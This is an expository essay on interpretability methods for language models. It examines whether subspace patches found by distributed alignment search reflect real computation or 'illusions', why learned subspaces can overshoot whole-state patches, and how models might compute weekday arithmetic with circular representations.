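Makelov and colleagues call a subspace patch an "interpretability illusion" when it works only by switching on a dormant pathway. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group includes the developers of DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)’s “Interpretability Illusion” Arguments*. They regard such subspaces as "simply discoveries about distributed representations". They also argue that the definition of an illusion covers explanations everyone would accept, and that the cases in GPT-2 result from how the directions were trained and scored.

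Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the shorter version that Makelov and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2024. In the longer version, which predates the reply, Makelov and colleagues thank him for pushing back on their framing and already concede some of the points in the reply.

### Can a faithful direction fail the splitting test?

For a direction $\mathbf{v}$ in an MLP's hidden layer, let $\mathbf{v}_n$ be the disconnected part and $\mathbf{v}_r$ the output-relevant part. Let $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ be the source activation minus the base activation. Wu and colleagues expand the patch formula and find that the MLP's output changes by

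$$(\boldsymbol{\Delta}\cdot\mathbf{v}_n)\,W_{out}\mathbf{v}_r + (\boldsymbol{\Delta}\cdot\mathbf{v}_r)\,W_{out}\mathbf{v}_r.$$

The first term comes from the prompts' difference along the disconnected part, and the second from their difference along the output-relevant part. Patching along $\mathbf{v}_r$ alone leaves only the second term. They define the illusion effect as the difference between the model's outputs after the two patches.

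They then apply this definition to the toy network with hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and output weights (0, 2, 1), where $h_3$ is supposed to be the faithful direction. If all three hidden units form the site, the kernel contains (0, −1, 2) as well as (1, 0, 0), because $2\times(-1) + 1\times 2 = 0$. So $h_3$ is not at right angles to the kernel, and it splits into a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and an output-relevant part (0, 0.4, 0.2).

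Patching from 5 into 1 along $h_3$ gives an output of 5. Now suppose we patch along only the output-relevant part of $h_3$, which is (0, 0.4, 0.2). The hidden states differ by (4, 0, 4), and the inner product of this difference with (0, 0.4, 0.2) is 0.8. The patch adds 0.8 times (0, 0.4, 0.2), which raises the output only from 1 to 1.8. This effect is 80 per cent smaller than that of the full patch, so by the definition, $h_3$ would be an illusion.

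This result depends on the length of the vector. The output-relevant part is only 0.45 long, whereas a subspace patch requires a direction of length one. If we rescale the part to (0, 0.89, 0.45), the hidden states differ by 1.79 along it, the patch adds (0, 1.6, 0.8), and the output is $2\times1.6 + 1.8 = 5$. The direction $h_3$ now passes with its full effect. Wu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the original code rescales the parts, but they say this makes the illusion effect even larger, whereas in their own example it removes the effect.

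Even after rescaling, the test doesn't distinguish the two directions in the toy network, because the mixed direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) also passes. The output is a single number, so the hidden layer has only one output-relevant direction, and both splits yield it. The test separates the directions only if $h_1$ and $h_2$ form the layer under test and $h_3$ bypasses it, as the residual stream bypasses an MLP.

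Wu and colleagues are right that a faithful direction may lie partly in the kernel. Earlier layers determine how activations vary, and that variation need not be orthogonal to the kernel. But this doesn't bias the rescaled test against a direction along which the prompts really differ. If $\boldsymbol{\Delta} = \delta\mathbf{v}$, the rescaled patch adds $\delta\mathbf{v}_r$, which has the same effect on the MLP's output as the original patch. So overlap with the kernel alone can't explain why the effect in GPT-2's MLP fell from 46.7 to 13.5 per cent.

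### The same network in other coordinates

The toy network raises a harder problem for the word "illusion". Let $\mathbf{w}_1 = (1, 0, 1)$ be its input weights and $\mathbf{w}_2 = (0, 2, 1)$ its output weights. Patching from $x'$ into $x$ along a direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length one gives

$$x + (x'-x)\,(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{w}_1)(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{w}_2).$$

The patch produces exactly $x'$ whenever the product of the two brackets is 1. For $h_3$ the product is $1\times1$, and for the mixed direction it is $0.71\times1.41$. Infinitely many other directions also give 1, so we can't use a perfect score to decide which one to call the carrier of the input.

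Both groups illustrate this by rotating the hidden layer and adjusting the weights so that the network still computes the same function:

| Axes | Hidden values | Output weights | Contributions to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $(x,\ 0,\ x)$ | (0, 2, 1) | $0,\ 0,\ x$ |
| Rotation by Makelov and colleagues | $(0.71x,\ -1.22x,\ 0)$ | (1.41, 0, 1.73) | $x,\ 0,\ 0$ |
| Rotation by Wu and colleagues | $(0.71x,\ -0.71x,\ x)$ | (1.41, 1.41, 1) | $x,\ -x,\ x$ |

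In both rotations, the first axis is the mixed direction. In Makelov and colleagues' rotation, only this axis carries the input to the output, while the second axis is disconnected and the third is dormant. The old $h_3$ equals −0.82 times the second axis plus 0.58 times the third, so it is now a mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the toy network and say they use it only for exposition.

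Makelov and colleagues maintain that it is not artificial in a transformer, where swapping the roles of the two directions would require axes that mix MLP activations with the residual stream. They argue against such mixing because different components seem to do different things. For example, tasks that manipulate text in the prompt often rely mainly on attention heads, while researchers have found MLPs involved in recalling facts and common word pairs. Makelov and colleagues concede that if one allows arbitrary mixing, calling the MLP subspace illusory becomes "much more tenuous".

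This argument is about which description to prefer, and it seems reasonable because the components have separate weights and researchers can measure what each adds to the residual stream. But it can't help researchers choose between two subspaces at the same site in the stream, because no component boundary separates them and, as Elhage and colleagues noted, the stream has no preferred axes. If two planes there could both shift a model's weekday answers, a researcher would have to find out which components write to each plane and which read from it.

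### Two subspaces that cancel

The rotation by Wu and colleagues avoids this objection because it mixes only $h_1$ and $h_2$, which are both in the MLP. They describe the result as computing $x - x + x$, where the MLP holds two copies of the input that make opposite contributions to the output. Patching along the mixed direction changes only the first copy, which gives $x' - x + x = x'$. Patching the whole MLP changes both copies, so they still cancel.

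Makelov and colleagues describe the same possibility. In their version, the sum and the difference of a disconnected direction and a dormant direction form two subspaces that both carry the variable, but their effects normally cancel. This also fits their GPT-2 results. Patching the learned direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7 per cent, while patching the whole MLP raised it by 8 per cent. If these effects are additive, patching the remaining dimensions of the MLP would raise it by about 55 percentage points.

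They can't rule this out for any particular layer, but they give three reasons for doubting it as a general account:

- The effect hardly depends on what the MLP has learned, since DAS also found a working direction in an MLP with random weights.
- Strong features that cancel almost exactly are unlikely to be common. Researchers have found attention heads that work against other heads, but these are whole components, each with its own output.
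- The cancelling reading would have to hold for nearly every MLP between two communicating components, although most known circuits use few components.

The random MLP is the best evidence of the three. Only the change caused by the patch reached the model, so the MLP contributed nothing in unpatched runs. Yet patching a direction in it shifted the model's preference, so a working patch is no evidence that training produced a pair of cancelling features. The other two reasons are judgements of plausibility, and they count more against the claim that cancellation happens everywhere than against any single case.

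More patching at the same layer on the same prompts can't show which reading is right, because both describe the same network and predict the same outputs. Testing the model on other ordinary text would help. If the MLP has learned two separate copies of the name-position signal, they may stop cancelling on some inputs. The MLP would then add position information to the residual stream, and the name-copying heads would respond to it. If the MLP's contribution stays constant wherever the model uses name position, describing the layer as two opposing copies doesn't help predict anything about normal runs.

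The cancelling reading also has to include both copies. If the claim were only that the mixed direction and $h_3$ each represent the input, setting both to their values for 5 should give an output of 5. In the toy network, it gives 9, because the copy with the negative sign keeps its old value and the sum becomes $5 - 1 + 5$. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that intervening on all the hidden directions can distinguish explanations that agree on one of them. But they expect several fully correct explanations to remain for a sufficiently complex model, especially if the causal model is simple.

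### Did the training and scoring create the effect?

Wu and colleagues agree that directions like the one in GPT-2's MLP will be common, but dispute that they are illusions. They also consider the evidence for such directions in GPT-2 weak, for four reasons.

One is the low interchange intervention accuracy. Patching the learned MLP direction produced the predicted name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, although GPT-2 answers 91.6 per cent of the prompts correctly. In their earlier work on Alpaca, scores were around 85 per cent even on prompts unlike the training data, so they interpret 4 per cent as a failure to find any relevant structure.

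They also object to the fractional logit difference decrease. If the correct name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the other name has the rest, the metric shows a decrease of about 50 per cent, although the model's choice is the same and its confidence has barely changed. The warning is sound, but it doesn't fit these prompts well. Their average logit difference is 3.3, so the model favours the correct name by about 27 to 1. A decrease of 46.7 per cent brings the odds down to about 6 to 1, which is a substantial shift.

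The criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts, so the corresponding causal model only returns the source's answer. Wu and colleagues think many directions could match that model without explaining anything. Makelov and colleagues themselves say in the conference version that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

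Overfitting is a less convincing explanation for the name task, where the test prompts used new names and a new sentence template. Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction in every layer on a dataset with only two names and one template. The effect was larger on the training prompts than on new ones, so overfitting did occur. But the effect was still greatest in layer 8, between the heads that produce the position signal and those that use it. The effect was above zero but low in some other layers, so a small dataset alone did not make DAS succeed in every layer.

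Finally, Wu and colleagues warn against drawing causal conclusions from how activations are distributed. They cite work on GPT-2 XL in which neurons that correlated strongly with a concept had little or no effect on tasks involving it. The warning is correct in general, but the distributions matter here because, in their own formula, the differences $\boldsymbol{\Delta}\cdot\mathbf{v}_n$ and $\boldsymbol{\Delta}\cdot\mathbf{v}_r$ determine how much each term contributes to the patch's effect. The formula combines these differences with the output matrix to calculate a causal effect.

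### The name task again

Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment with GPT-2 Small. They trained single directions on 200 pairs of prompts, using two sentence templates for training and a third for testing. These are the scores at the last token in layer 8:

| Site | IIA |
|---|---|
| Residual stream before the layer | 11% |
| Attention output | 48% |
| Residual stream after the layer | about 70% |
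| MLP input | 0% |
| MLP hidden activations | 4% |
| MLP output | 0% |

Boundless DAS, which can use more dimensions, scored 61 per cent in the residual stream after the layer and at most 1 per cent in the MLP activations of any layer. Single directions at earlier tokens scored about zero. Even a direction trained on all 16 earlier tokens together, one layer below, scored only 3 per cent.

The scores closely match the original ones, and both groups conclude that the attention heads supply the position signal and the MLP does not. Wu and colleagues also say that the MLP activations carry hardly any information about name position, but a low IIA doesn't show that. The disconnected part of the learned MLP direction separates the two name orders well, so an observer can decode name position from it even though the layer doesn't pass that information on.

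The MLP scores are also consistent with a dormant pathway. A search in the hidden layer can exploit the kernel of the output matrix, but a search in the MLP's output can't, because the matrix has already removed everything in the kernel. The difference between 4 and 0 per cent is too small to be strong evidence, and the logit differences would be useful as well.

Another result weakens the claim that a score of 4 per cent means nothing relevant was found. Wu and colleagues trained a direction in each attention head of layer 8 separately, and every head scored 0 per cent. This includes heads 6 and 10, which earlier work had identified as sources of the position signal and whose removal lowered the joint score most. Even together, these two heads scored less than 20 per cent. If a low score makes the MLP irrelevant, each of these heads is irrelevant too. Makelov and colleagues argued, when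 they chose a metric based on logits, that a single component can matter without being able to change the final answer.

### Controlling a model and explaining it

Makelov and colleagues start by observing that researchers use subspace patches both to change a model's behaviour and to locate the features behind it. Most of the disagreement over the word "illusion" comes from treating these two aims as one.

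Someone who wants to control a model can use a dormant pathway. The intervention should work on new prompts and leave other behaviour intact, but it does not have to follow the route the model normally uses. The MLP direction in GPT-2 is a poor way to control the model because it rarely changes the answer, and the directions for facts are unproven because each was tested on only one pair.

Steering doesn't require the disconnected part. In the toy network, the patch along the mixed direction added (2, 2, 0) to the hidden state, but adding (0, 2, 0) also gives an output of 5. The disconnected part only determined how far the patch moved the activation, because it was the part along which the two inputs differed. In steering, one can set that distance directly.

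An explanation of normal computation has to describe what happens without the patch. On ordinary prompts for the name task, the MLP's contribution hardly changes with name position, so the learned direction doesn't explain how GPT-2 picks the name. The word "illusion" fits the mistaken inference that the model gets its answer from the patched direction, but it doesn't fit the patch's effect, which is real. Wu and colleagues would treat well-supported cases as evidence of "latent causal structure", which is accurate if the phrase refers to what the network could do under intervention.

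The same applies to a plane of weekdays in an MLP. If rotating activations in the plane reliably moves the model's answer by the intended number of days, the plane is useful for controlling the answer. To claim that the model normally gets the weekday from the plane, a researcher would also have to show that the MLP's output varies with the weekday when no activations are patched, and that later components use this variation to reach the answer.

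## Why do learned subspaces often change the output more than the whole activation does?

Patching a subspace learned by DAS often moves the output further than patching the whole state, even though the whole-state patch copies everything that the source run computed at that site, including the part inside the subspace. In the GPT-2 name task, for example, the learned direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than the whole activation, although Makelov and colleagues had good evidence that the model uses that direction. In *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), Toygar Tanyel and Serkan Ayvaz of the University of Southern Denmark call the difference between the two effects the excess. They trace most of it to the loss used to train DAS.

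### The parts add up to the whole

Let $z$ be the logit of the source's answer minus the logit of the base's answer, so that a successful patch raises $z$. Let $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ be the source activation minus the base activation, and let $\mathbf{w}$ be the gradient of $z$ with respect to the activation. Adding a vector $\mathbf{v}$ to the activation then changes $z$ by about $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}$. This first-order approximation treats the later layers as linear.

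A whole-state patch adds $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$. A patch of a subspace with orthonormal columns $\mathbf{P}$ adds only $\mathbf{P}\mathbf{P}^\top\boldsymbol{\Delta}$. Since

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\Delta} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{P}\mathbf{P}^\top\boldsymbol{\Delta} + \mathbf{w}\cdot\big(\boldsymbol{\Delta}-\mathbf{P}\mathbf{P}^\top\boldsymbol{\Delta}\big),$$

the effect of the subspace and the effect of everything outside it add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole raises $z$ by 4 and the subspace raises it by 6, patching only the remaining dimensions must lower it by 2.

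A subspace can change the output more than the whole activation does even when the remaining dimensions contain no feature that works against the answer, so a larger effect doesn't show that the subspace has isolated the right feature. Tanyel and Ayvaz give a two-dimensional example. Let the change be $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ = (1, 0) and the gradient $\mathbf{w}$ = (1, 1). The two prompts differ only in the first coordinate, and copying it has an effect of 1, the same as copying the whole activation. Patching along (0.92, 0.38), the direction halfway between the change and the gradient, adds (0.85, 0.35), which has an effect of 1.207. The remainder is (0.15, −0.35), with an effect of −0.207.

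The second coordinate is the same in both prompts, so it holds no competing feature. Patching along the diagonal direction still changes it by 0.35, and the remainder counteracts the patch's effect only because it reverses that change.

If the gradient is instead (0, 1), later layers respond only to the second coordinate, which is the same for both prompts. Patching the whole state then has no effect, but a patch along (0.71, 0.71) adds (0.5, 0.5) and changes the output by 0.5. Makelov and colleagues call this a dormant pathway, with the first coordinate disconnected and the second dormant.

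The sum also holds for the imaginary MLP with a disconnected weekday circle and a dormant plane. Patching the diagonal plane from Thursday into Monday changes the answer to Thursday, while patching the whole layer leaves it at Monday. Patching only the rest of the layer would move the point that later layers receive directly away from Thursday, from (1, 0) to (2.90, −0.43).

### How large can the excess get?

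To average over many pairs of prompts, Tanyel and Ayvaz collect the changes and gradients in a matrix:

$$\mathbf{M} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{w}\boldsymbol{\Delta}^\top + \boldsymbol{\Delta}\mathbf{w}^\top\big].$$

They calculate each gradient halfway between the base and source activations, which makes the approximation more accurate. To first order, the mean effects are then:

- $\mathbf{d}^\top\mathbf{M}\mathbf{d}$ for a patch along a single direction $\mathbf{d}$, which is at most the largest eigenvalue of $\mathbf{M}$;
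- $\mathrm{tr}(\mathbf{P}^\top\mathbf{M}\mathbf{P})$ for a patch of $k$ dimensions, which is at most the sum of the $k$ largest eigenvalues;
- $\mathrm{tr}\,\mathbf{M}$ for the whole-state patch, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues.

The trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In the example with gradient (1, 1), the matrix has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0). Its eigenvalues are 1.207 and −0.207, which add up to the whole-state effect of 1. A subspace can have a larger effect than the whole state by leaving out directions with negative eigenvalues.

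The formula becomes simpler when the gradients of all pairs point the same way. If $\theta$ is the angle between that shared direction and the average change, and it is below 90 degrees, the largest possible effect divided by the whole-state effect is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right).$$

At 45 degrees the ratio is 1.21. As the angle approaches 90 degrees, the whole-state effect shrinks towards zero and the ratio grows without limit. The dormant pathway is one end of this continuous range, and a subspace far from that end can still change the output more than the whole activation does.

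Conversely, a direction without an excess may still work through a dormant pathway. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, with hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, patching along the mixed direction has exactly the same effect as copying all three hidden units. The network's angle is about 72 degrees, so some other direction has a larger effect. Patching an input of 5 into an input of 1 along that other direction would raise the output to 9.3. The size of an effect can therefore show that a patch does more than the network does by itself, but it can't show that the network uses the patched direction.

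### What the training loss selects

DAS is usually trained to minimise cross-entropy, as it was in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. This loss keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable. Suppose that the model, run normally on the source prompt, gives its answer a probability of 80 per cent. A patch that reproduces this has a loss of 0.22. A direction that pushes the probability to 99 per cent has a loss of 0.01, so gradient descent moves towards that direction, even though the resulting probability is higher than the model normally produces.

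Tanyel and Ayvaz call such a loss effect-seeking, because it keeps falling as the patch's effect grows. They contrast it with target-aimed losses, such as the squared difference between the patch's effect and a chosen value, which rise again if the effect overshoots the target. Principal components, probes and differences of means don't depend on the patch's effect.

Bao and colleagues proposed another alternative in *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions* (2026). They argue that maximising an answer's probability makes steering prone to overfitting. Their variant of DAS, CDAS, keeps the same patch but trains it to reproduce the source run's probabilities for all possible next tokens. The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In the example above, this loss would penalise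 a rise to 99 per cent.

### Changing only the loss

We can compare these losses most cleanly at the readout, the residual stream at the last token after the final layer. A whole-state patch there always reproduces the source run's output, so its effect equals the total effect $T$, the change in $z$ from replacing the entire prompt. We therefore know exactly how much a patch should change $z$.

Tanyel and Ayvaz assembled 90 tasks on grammar, sentiment, facts about entities, and the choice between two names. They trained single directions in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, and kept the 1,168 model-task combinations with enough test pairs and a clear effect of the prompts. For each loss, they started training from the same three random directions.

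The effect of cross-entropy DAS exceeded $T$ in 1,103 of the 1,168 cases, with a median of 1.64 to 3.00 times $T$, depending on the model. When the loss was a squared error with each pair's total effect as the target, the median distance from $T$ was 3 per cent. CDAS was also generally close to $T$, with medians of 0.91 to 1.06 times $T$ per model, but individual cases ranged from −0.15 to 1.95 times $T$.

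Only the loss differed between the runs, so this is strong evidence that the loss determines the size of the effect. It is much weaker evidence that the squared error finds a better direction, because many directions have an effect of exactly $T$, and training towards $T$ only guarantees that DAS finds one of them.

The theory also predicted how large an effect training with cross-entropy could produce. In tasks with only two possible answers, the median angle between the shared gradient and the average change was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives a maximum of about 3.3 times $T$. The maximum predicted from the angle, which was measured before any training, was within 2 to 6 per cent of the largest effect a direct search found (medians per model, excluding Gemma-2-9B). Gemma-2 limits its final logits to a fixed range, which makes the straight-line approximation less accurate.

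One rival explanation is that the prompts also differ in a second feature, which reduces the effect of patching the whole state. In some of the grammar tasks, for instance, the source has a different noun as well as a different grammatical number. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt these tasks so that only the number changed, and DAS still exceeded $T$ in all 84 cases.

Testing on new prompts that resemble the training prompts doesn't remove the excess either. A direction that overshoots for every name will also overshoot for names that weren't in the training data. When trained on some sentence templates of the name task and tested on others, DAS exceeded $T$ in all 13 cases with two names. The median effect fell below $T$ on less similar prompts, to 0.45 with a different grammatical construction and 0.83 with an unrelated sentiment template. This matters when reading studies of DAS, which usually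 rely on good results on held-out pairs as evidence against overfitting.

### Subspaces of 2 to 64 dimensions

A weekday circle needs at least two dimensions, so a problem that affected only single directions would matter less for it. Tanyel and Ayvaz also trained subspaces with 2, 4, 16 and 64 dimensions at the readout. Where a subspace could clearly exceed $T$ at both sizes, nearly every case that was above $T$ with one dimension stayed above it with more. Three cases lost statistical significance at one size.

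With two possible answers, the extra dimensions barely changed the effect. The median effect of larger subspaces was 0.97 to 1.01 times that of a single direction, depending on the model. The theory predicts this, because $\mathbf{M}$ has only one positive eigenvalue if all the gradients point the same way.

The result was different in a version of the name task with twenty names, where the test prompts contrast more than forty pairs of answers. A single direction reached only 0.15 to 0.23 times $T$. With 16 dimensions, DAS reached 1.13 to 1.60 times $T$.

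For example, suppose one pair of prompts has $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ = $\mathbf{w}$ = (1, 0) and another has $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ = $\mathbf{w}$ = (0, 1). The whole-state patch has an effect of 1 on each pair. Any single direction has an average effect of only 0.5, because its effects on the two pairs sum to 1. A plane reaches an average of 1, so it has no excess. If the activation has other coordinates that affect the output but don't differ between the prompts, a tilted plane can have an average effect above 1.

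Weekday questions have seven answers, so they probably resemble the task with twenty names more than the two-answer tasks. An improvement from one dimension to several could mean the feature needs the extra dimensions, but some of the improvement could also be excess. Any growth beyond the effect of the whole-state patch is not evidence of a higher-dimensional feature.

Even a very large subspace can change the output more than the whole activation does. The researchers trained a patch that copied everything except one direction, and it exceeded $T$ in 1,129 of the 1,149 cases where this was clearly possible, because the omitted direction would have pushed the output back. The very large learned regions in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* could therefore exceed $T$ despite their size.

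### Inside the network

At most sites inside a model, the whole-state effect is smaller than $T$ because the output also depends on other token positions, so the effect must be measured separately at each site. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it in six models with up to 1 billion parameters, at every second layer and at the last token of each part of the sentence. They covered 78 tasks and 18,221 sites that the change in the prompt could affect.

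Cross-entropy DAS had a larger effect than the whole-state patch at 16,489 of these sites, or 90 per cent. The median difference there was 0.14 times $T$. In one example, the prompt given to Qwen2.5-0.5B is "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", and the other prompt has "vile" and "hated" in place of "sweet" and "cherished". At the word "cherished" in layer 10, the whole-state patch had an effect of 0.09 times $T$, but patching only the learned direction had an effect of 0.86 times $T$.

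Most of that extra effect depended on attention. A patch can change both the information at a position and how much later layers attend to it, because an attention head calculates the position's score from its activation. Suppose a head gives the patched position 1 per cent of its attention, and the difference between the prompts doesn't affect the score. Patching the whole activation leaves the attention at 1 per cent. Patching along a learned direction can change it, because that direction can mix the difference between the prompts with the direction to which the score responds. If the score rises by 5, the position receives about 60 per cent of the attention.

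To measure how much this matters, the researchers held all later attention weights at their values from the base run and repeated the patches. This removed 58 per cent of the total excess but left 90 per cent of the whole-state effect. Nearly all the excess disappeared at "cherished". It stayed at the last word, because the model computes its answer from that position and the patch can affect the answer without going through attention.

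The choice of loss also made a difference inside the network, but the choice of target became more important. Squared error with $T$ as the target still gave a median excess of 0.09 times $T$, because $T$ is larger than what most sites contribute. When the target was each site's own whole-state effect, the excess almost disappeared.

The excess can also occur without training. Patching along either the average change or the average gradient had about 0.9 times the total effect of patching the whole state, but patching along the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times that effect. These totals exclude the name tasks. The choice of direction alone can therefore produce an excess, and training with cross-entropy is one way to find such a direction.

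### The route test

A learned direction may have an effect at a site where the whole-state patch has none. To find such sites, Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a route test that compares the two in several steps:

1. Measure the whole-state effect at the site alone. Then patch the site together with one other part of the sentence at the same layer, and subtract the effect of patching that other part alone. Use the training prompts to choose whichever version has the larger effect, and measure it on the test prompts.
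2. Measure the effect of the learned direction at the site, once normally and once with later attention held fixed.
3. If the whole-state effect is clearly above zero, report the learned effect as a multiple of it. A multiple clearly above one is an excess.
4. If the whole-state effect is not clearly above zero, but the learned effect is and also clearly exceeds it, call the site off-route.

The second measurement in step 1 allows for information that matters only when two words change together. The movie review and a second prompt, "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very", give a range of results:

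| Site in Qwen2.5-0.5B | Learned effect | Whole-state effect | Share of learned effect lost with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 3% |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 89% |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Second "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | 88% |
| "very" in the doctor prompt, layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | 12% |

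The effects are given in multiples of $T$, and the last two sites are off-route. The six models had 4,300 off-route sites, nearly a quarter of the total, but most of the learned effects there were small, with a median of 0.04 times $T$. Aiming the loss at the source run's output, as CDAS does, didn't help much. Of the 4,630 sites with no clear whole-state effect, 3,720 were off-route with CDAS and 4,300 with cross-entropy.

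Off-route sites show the pattern expected from a dormant pathway. But the whole-state effect would also be zero if a site held two copies of a feature whose effects cancel, as Wu and colleagues suggest for GPT-2's MLP. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave that dispute open. Their test measures only the site's overall contribution when all of its content changes, so it can't show which description is right.

It can also miss some of what the model does, because it covers at most two parts of a sentence at once, and only the last token of each part. If a model spreads a feature over three words, each word may look off-route even though the model uses all of them.

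### A benchmark ranking reconsidered

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared seven ways of choosing a direction on 29 grammar tasks. One task tests whether a model continues "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". The score is the change in $z$ caused by the patch, taken at the best part of the sentence for each layer and averaged over layers. DAS scored far higher than every other method.

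They suspected that DAS could force arbitrary answers, so they added a control in which the correct continuations were unrelated words such as "dog" and "give". Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on this control. These are some of the results for Pythia-6.9b, their largest model, with Tanyel and Ayvaz's comparison in the last column:

| Method | Score | Selectivity | Median score relative to whole-state patch |
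|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 | 0.65 or 0.85, depending on settings |
| Difference of means | 2.91 | 2.85 | 0.71 |
| First principal component | 1.81 | 1.50 | 0.41 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The probe and the difference of means score higher than DAS on selectivity. Arora and colleagues concluded that much of DAS's advantage comes from access to the model's outputs during training. The last column supports this conclusion, because DAS scores more than twice as high as the whole-state patch, which transfers everything at the site but learns nothing.

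Tanyel and Ayvaz also found an error in the benchmark's released code. It swaps the token positions of the base and source prompts, so in 19 of the 29 tasks some patches use the wrong token. They corrected this and reran the five models with up to 410 million parameters. On those 19 tasks, the difference of means had scored 0.58 to 0.78 times as much as the whole-state patch. After the correction it scored 0.96 to 0.98 times as much, and the probes rose to about the same level. DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as much as the whole-state patch, so the error didn't cause that excess, though it had exaggerated the lead of DAS over the simpler methods.

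Some of what Arora and colleagues inferred from DAS still holds after the correction. In one task, "No" at the start of a sentence makes "any" a likely continuation later. They used DAS in Pythia-1b to follow this information from word to word, ending at the main verb. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment with whole-state patches and found the same path. But DAS also gave an effect of 1.1 to 1.4 times $T$ at "No" in layers 6 to 8, where the whole-state effect was at most 0.06 times $T$. Holding attention fixed removed at least 97 per cent of the DAS effect there. A researcher who had only the DAS results could conclude that the model still relied on that position.

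### What carries over to weekday subspaces

None of the 90 tasks involves weekdays or months. Inside the models, Tanyel and Ayvaz tested only single directions, and they examined the four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on three grammar tasks. It is therefore unknown whether a learned plane in the early layers of Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B would have a similar excess. All the models were base models without instruction tuning. Nobody appears to have replicated the results or published a reply. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked the algebra with a proof assistant, but the first-order theory describes the readout better than the inside of a network. At 4,894 of the inner sites, DAS exceeded the theoretical maximum for a single direction, mostly through attention.

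The whole-state comparison also requires prompts that differ only in the feature being tested. For example, "Two days from Monday" and "Two days from Thursday" differ only in the day. If two prompts differ in both the day and the offset, a whole-state patch may carry over both, so we can't use its effect to judge how far a patch of the day alone should move the answer.

Accuracy scores such as IIA can hide an excessive effect on the output. If the whole-state patch and the learned subspace both give the right day on every prompt, both score 100 per cent, even if one of them makes the model far more confident than it ever is on its own. The weekday subspaces of Feucht and colleagues scored over 98 per cent, which leaves almost no room for an excessive effect to raise the score. Reporting the logit difference as well would reveal such an effect.

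This problem is less likely to affect the circles found by Engels and colleagues, because they fitted the plane to the activations and not to the model's answers. Their intervention also roughly matched the whole-state patch in the early layers, which is reassuring but doesn't directly test the decomposition, because they replaced the rest of the activation with its average.

Another way to avoid effect-seeking losses is to divide the activation into subspaces that carry independent information. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) does this by minimising the mutual information between subspaces, and argues that the method should not produce the mixtures that Makelov and colleagues describe. For example, a disconnected coordinate $x$ and a dormant coordinate fixed at zero are independent, but along the two diagonals between them,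 the coordinates are both $0.71x$ (up to sign), so each determines the other completely. This is a good argument against that particular mixture, but independence in the activations doesn't show that later layers use a subspace, so a plane found this way would still need a causal test.

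## Does the model compute with the weekday circle?

An intervention like that of Engels and colleagues changes the starting day, but the model still has to add the duration. Feucht and colleagues found good evidence that Llama-3.1-8B adds the day and the duration as ordinary numbers and then converts the sum back into a day, rather than rotating the weekday circle.

### Addition by rotation

A circle suits calendar arithmetic because a full turn ends where it started. If Monday is at angle zero and each day adds one seventh of a turn, then adding a duration to a weekday means adding their angles. Saturday is at five sevenths and four days is four sevenths, so the sum is nine sevenths. This is the same point as two sevenths, Wednesday, so the addition needs no separate rule for passing from Sunday to Monday.

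A network has coordinates to work with, not angles, so it would need the trigonometric identities

$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y,\qquad \sin(x+y)=\sin x\cos y+\cos x\sin y.$$

For Tuesday (0.62, 0.78) and three days (−0.90, 0.43), the angle-addition identities give (−0.90, −0.43), which is Friday. Both identities multiply coordinates of one input by coordinates of the other. A linear map can't multiply its inputs together, so the network needs a non-linear step, such as an MLP.

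Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this method in small transformers trained only to add numbers modulo a prime $p$, and confirmed it by analysing the weights and activations and removing individual Fourier components. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the last step as checking every candidate answer $c$ by undoing a rotation by $c$, with the highest logit going to the candidate that best cancels the combined rotation. Candidate $c$ scores $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$, where the frequency $k$ sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie on the circle. With $p = 113$ and $k = 1$, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. With $k = 20$, the neighbours score only 0.44, but some other wrong answers score highly. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular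 Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), these transformers used three to eight frequencies, which helps because only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

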